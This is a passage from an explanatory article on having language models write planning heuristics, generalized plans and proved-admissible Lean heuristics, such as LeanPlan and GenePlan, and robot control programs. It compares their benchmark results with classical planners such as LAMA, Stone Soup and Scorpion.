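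AutoToS, a later version, replaces the person with automatic tests. Katz and colleagues, who helped develop both systems, note that AutoToS accepts each revision the model suggests without comparing alternatives. In *Thought of Search*, people also had to choose a representation for states, such as the set of towers used here.

### Heuristics in Python

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had models write heuristics, so that the search no longer had to be blind. Their method works as follows:

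1. The prompt contains the PDDL domain, its smallest and largest training tasks, and example heuristics for two other domains.
2. The model answers the same prompt 25 times, which gives 25 heuristics.
3. Pyperplan, a simple teaching planner written in Python, tries each heuristic on the training tasks using greedy best-first search.
4. The system keeps the heuristic that solves the most training tasks and uses it for every later task in the domain.

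A bad heuristic can make the search slow, but it can't make a plan invalid, because the planner itself applies the actions.

The heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds 1 for each block mentioned in the goal that is in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of that block. The estimate can be far too high. Turning a tower of ten blocks upside down takes 20 actions, but the estimate is 100 if the goal specifies where every block belongs, because the heuristic counts the upper blocks again for each block beneath them. The heuristic can still guide greedy search, which uses the estimates only to rank states.

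The test tasks, 90 in each of eight domains, came from the learning track of the 2023 competition. They were much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, the largest test task had 488 blocks, compared with 29 for the largest training task. The table comes from an undated *leaderboard* on Corrêa's website, which has no model newer than GPT-5. The first three result columns show existing planning methods, and the last two show heuristics written by models.

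| Domain | FF heuristic | LAMA | Stone Soup | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 27 | 55 | 58 | 66 | 79 |
| Childsnack | 25 | 35 | 45 | 22 | 61 |
| Floortile | 12 | 12 | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 34 | 68 | 64 | 32 | 40 |
| Sokoban | 36 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 64 | 70 | 68 |
| Transport | 41 | 66 | 64 | 59 | 70 |
| **Total** | 295 | 396 | 448 | 373 | 450 |

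GPT-5's heuristics solved two more tasks than Fast Downward Stone Soup, which combines several planning methods. That is effectively a tie, but the heuristics ran in an unoptimised Python planner with plain greedy search, while Stone Soup is fast C++ code, so the heuristics must be good. But they did much worse than Stone Soup in Rovers, Floortile and Sokoban.

In the Spanner domain, R1's heuristic assigns each loose nut its own spanner and adds a large penalty if there are too few spanners, so it can detect dead ends that the delete relaxation misses.

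Generating the R1 heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain. About 8.5 percent of them crashed on every training task, compared with 64.5 percent of those from a much smaller version of R1, so it helps to generate several.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), by Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, applies the idea to tasks with numbers and to some that are hard to write in PDDL. It describes each task in code and has the model write a heuristic for it. Planning with these heuristics often matched the best numeric planners, but Corrêa and colleagues point out that the method requires new model calls for every task.

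### Programs that plan without searching

A **generalized plan** is a program that takes any task from a domain and returns a plan for it. Gupta and Nau's simple recipe for Blocksworld would be one if someone wrote it as code.

In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2023), Silver, Dan and colleagues had a model summarise the domain, describe a strategy in words and implement it in Python. Their system ran the program on training tasks and sent any errors back to the model. This feedback can help the model fix faulty code, but it doesn't help much if the strategy is wrong.

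In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), Stein, Hodel and colleagues therefore had the model write its strategy as pseudocode. The model worked through the pseudocode on example tasks and corrected its mistakes before writing Python. The resulting programs solved every test task in 14 benchmark domains.

Those methods accept any valid plan. *GenePlan*, from J.P. Morgan, also tries to make the plans short. It keeps up to ten programs and repeatedly shows some of the better ones to GPT-4o, which combines and alters them to make new ones. After every ten new programs, it keeps the ten whose plans for the training tasks are shortest on average, and it stops after ten rounds.

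The researchers tested the final programs on 30 tasks in each of eight domains. They scored each plan by dividing the length of the best plan any method found by the plan's own length, and they gave failures zero. *GenePlan* averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for LAMA with 30 minutes per task and 0.64 for Silver and colleagues' method using GPT-4o. Its programs solved all 240 tasks, taking about half a second on each. But in a new domain about running research projects they scored only 0.71, so their plans there were roughly 40 percent longer than the best ones found.

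When the researchers replaced the names in the PDDL files with generic ones such as "action1", *GenePlan* produced no program that solved anything. This result with GPT-4o may not hold for newer models, which depend less on names when they plan directly.

A program that solves every test task may still fail on other tasks in the domain. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, from September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For 12 of 13 domains, the model proved that its program returns a valid plan for every valid task.

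The user has to define which tasks are valid. In Spanner, for example, there must be at least as many spanners as nuts, and the path must not loop. Without such conditions, the claim might be false, because no program can solve an impossible task. The system also checked that the model had not changed the statement it was supposed to prove or added an assumption.

For some domains, GPT-5.6 Sol returned a message that the full proof was too complex. It did better when the researchers let it sketch the proof first and fill in the missing parts one at a time. The strategies came from Stein and colleagues' earlier work, revised where necessary, so the experiment mainly tested the model's ability to write code and proofs rather than to invent strategies.

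### LeanPlan: a heuristic with a proof

A program that always returns a valid plan may still return one that is longer than necessary. In *LeanPlan*, from October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic in Lean and a proof that it is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the distance to the goal. A* search with that heuristic is guaranteed to return a shortest plan.

Since an estimate of zero everywhere would also be admissible, the hard part is writing a heuristic that guides the search well. The process has four steps:

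1. An ordinary program translates the PDDL domain into Lean.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol receives the translation, the training tasks and the results of the optimal planner Scorpion on those tasks. It writes a heuristic, a proof, and checks for anything the proof assumes. In Blocksworld, for instance, it may assume that no block has two others directly on top of it.
3. The model compiles the code, runs the planner and revises its work until it judges that it can't improve the heuristic further.
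4. A separate program rebuilds everything and rejects proofs with skipped steps or new axioms. It accepts the heuristic only if A* solves at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and expands fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

The model tried about ten heuristics per domain on average, which took 70 minutes and cost $17.30. *LeanPlan* can then use the accepted heuristic on new tasks without calling the model or proving anything again. By contrast, Dold and colleagues' optimality certificates require a new proof for every task.

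The heuristic for Miconic, the lift domain, is short enough to work through:

h = 2W + R + F

W is the number of passengers still waiting, and R is the number in the lift. F is the number of floors the lift still has to visit to pick people up or let them out, not counting its current floor. Each waiting passenger needs two actions, one to board and one to leave, while a passenger in the lift only needs to leave. The lift can travel between any two floors in one action.

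Suppose the lift is at floor 1, carrying one passenger to floor 5. Two people are waiting on floor 2, one going to floor 3 and the other to floor 5. Then W is 2, R is 1, and F is 3 (floors 2, 3 and 5), so the estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 + 3 = 8. The shortest plan also has eight actions: three moves, two boardings and three exits.

The heuristic meets the two conditions for admissibility given earlier. At the goal, nobody is waiting or riding, so the estimate is zero. As the table shows, no action lowers the estimate by more than its cost of 1.

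| Action | Fall in 2W + R | Fall in F | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the lift | 0 | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Passenger boards | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Passenger leaves | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Boarding turns a waiting passenger, who counts for 2, into a riding one, who counts for 1. Neither boarding nor leaving lowers F, because both happen at the lift's current floor, which F already leaves out.

The estimate can be too low. If one person wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3 and another from floor 3 to floor 2, a lift starting at floor 1 has to visit one of those floors twice. The heuristic counts each floor once, so it estimates six actions when the shortest plan has seven.

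*LeanPlan* reports a comparison with Scorpion on ten competition domains and three new ones, with 90 tasks per domain and five minutes per task. The new domains were unpublished, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not have seen them in public training data. They involve aligning coupled wheels (Orrery), moving water between tanks (Cisterns) and arranging the units of a quantum computer (Qubit Routing). The table shows how many tasks each planner solved optimally.

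| Domain | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 16 |
| Ferry | 19 | 29 |
| Floortile | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic | 40 | 37 |
| Rovers | 17 | 18 |
| Satellite | 27 | 25 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 17 | 14 |
| **Competition total** | 221 | 281 |
| Orrery | 18 | 20 |
| Cisterns | 26 | 25 |
| Qubit Routing | 7 | 22 |
| **New-domain total** | 51 | 67 |

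Spanner accounts for 42 of the 60 extra competition tasks. The main advantage there, as in R1's heuristic, is a test for whether too few spanners are left. Without Spanner, *LeanPlan* would still be ahead by 209 tasks to 191. It also solved 53 of the 595 competition tasks that had more objects than any training task for their domain, while Scorpion solved 13.

The improvement came from the heuristics rather than from a faster program. When neither planner used a heuristic, *LeanPlan* solved 154 competition tasks and Scorpion 157. But the short time limit may have put Scorpion at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to reduce the maximum time for dividing action costs among its abstractions from the recommended 1,000 seconds to 150.

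The proofs have several gaps:

- **Unsolvable tasks.** *LeanPlan* treats any estimate of 2⁴⁰ or more as infinite and discards the state, although in principle a plan with a higher cost could exist. If it runs out of states, it therefore reports only that it found no plan.
- **Tasks that break the assumptions.** *LeanPlan* refuses to use a heuristic on a task that fails its checks. This happened with three of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns.
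- **Other software.** The guarantee depends on Lean itself, on the program that reads the PDDL files, and on the definitions that express PDDL's rules in Lean.
- **The description of the problem.** If the PDDL files are wrong, the plan is optimal only for the wrong problem.

The proofs also cover only domains in which every action costs the same. The checks unexpectedly revealed that a Floortile training task from the 2023 competition mistakenly marked a tile as clear when a robot was on it.

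### Writing programs for robots

Robot problems often require both choosing actions and reasoning about geometry. A robot packing parts into a box has to decide which part to move first, but the shapes of the parts and the reach of its arm determine which moves are possible. Planners for such problems usually need a lot of hand-written knowledge about each problem.

In September, *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could do this work. Each agent received a description of the task, a simulator and $20 of model usage. It could run experiments in the simulator while it wrote a program to control the robot. The researchers then ran the finished program, without the model, on 100 new versions of the problem. They repeated this five times for each agent in 28 simulated environments.

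Hand-engineered planners were available for 16 of these. The table shows average success rates. The last column is for agents that could also read the simulator's source code.

| Method | 16 environments (%) | All 28 (%) | All 28, with source code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered planners | 47 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82 | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95 | 86 | 95 |

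The programs were also faster. In environments where the number of objects varied and a planner was available, Astra's took half a second of computation per problem on average and Opus's took 2.1 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

Running experiments seems to have been important. Silver and colleagues' earlier method, in which the model can't choose its own tests, solved only 28 percent with Opus 5, the source code and the same budget. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers turned off the model's extended reasoning for the earlier method. But experiments clearly helped in one logged run, where Opus calibrated its model of a robot arm by moving a cube and comparing the predicted positions with the actual ones. This reduced the typical error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres.

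Even Astra mostly failed at some tasks that involve many small objects. Without the source code, it succeeded 3 percent of the time in a sweeping environment and 14 percent in one that required scooping and pouring. Unlike *LeanPlan*'s heuristics, all the programs came without a proof. They also received the exact position of every object, which a real robot would have to work out from its sensors.

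### The case for building planners

In a June 2026 position paper, Katz and colleagues argue that language models should be used while a planner is being built, not each time someone needs a plan. If a model plans directly, none of the computation spent on one problem carries over to the next, whereas code can be tested, maintained and reused.

They think programs that produce actions directly come closest to what realistic agents need, because such programs can loop and gather information while running, as the earlier task of paying all of a user's friends requires. But some tasks still need search, so they consider a combination of methods most promising. For example, a program could handle the overall procedure while a planner handles the parts that need search.

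Jendrik Seipp, one of *LeanPlan*'s developers, reached a similar conclusion in his talk "LLMs don't even need to plan — they can build planners" at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026). Katz and colleagues argue partly that language models are unreliable when they plan directly, but Seipp accepts that the best models now beat the strongest classical planners in several benchmark domains. He still thinks that planning directly with them is rarely the best choice, because having a model build parts of a planner is faster and cheaper, uses far less energy, and can preserve guarantees such as optimality.

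Seipp's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on models continuing to plan badly. But it assumes people have many tasks from the same domain.

### Costs, training tasks and Sokoban

*LeanPlan*'s $17.30 comes to about 19 cents per task when spread over 90 test tasks. Someone with a single task would pay the full $17.30 and wait more than an hour, and the task might still not be solvable within the time limit. *GenePlan*'s developers calculated how many tasks it takes before writing a program saves time compared with running LAMA on each one. They found that it takes two tasks in a trading domain but 355 in a hiking domain, where LAMA needed less than three seconds per task.

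Someone also has to supply training tasks. *GenePlan* used five to ten per domain, and *LeanPlan* used 20 in the new domains and about 90 to 100 in the others. If these tasks are too similar, the model may write code that works only for them. In one of the robot environments, Astra's programs sorted cubes into bins by a rule that worked with four cubes but failed every time with 20. *LeanPlan* at least detects when a task breaks its assumptions. A more varied training set might have prevented its three refusals in Cisterns.

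Some domains have no simple strategy for a model to find. In Sokoban, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a program usually has to search. *GenePlan* tried to write its own search algorithm for Sokoban, but the resulting program solved none of the tasks, while Fast Downward solved most of them within 30 minutes.

Writing only a heuristic avoids reinventing the search, but it has not produced an advantage in Sokoban either. GPT-5's heuristic solved 30 of the 90 leaderboard tasks, while LAMA solved 40. *LeanPlan* came within one task of Scorpion but usually expanded more states. Its heuristic calculates how far each box has to go, ignoring the other boxes, whereas Scorpion's abstractions probably capture some of the ways boxes block one another.
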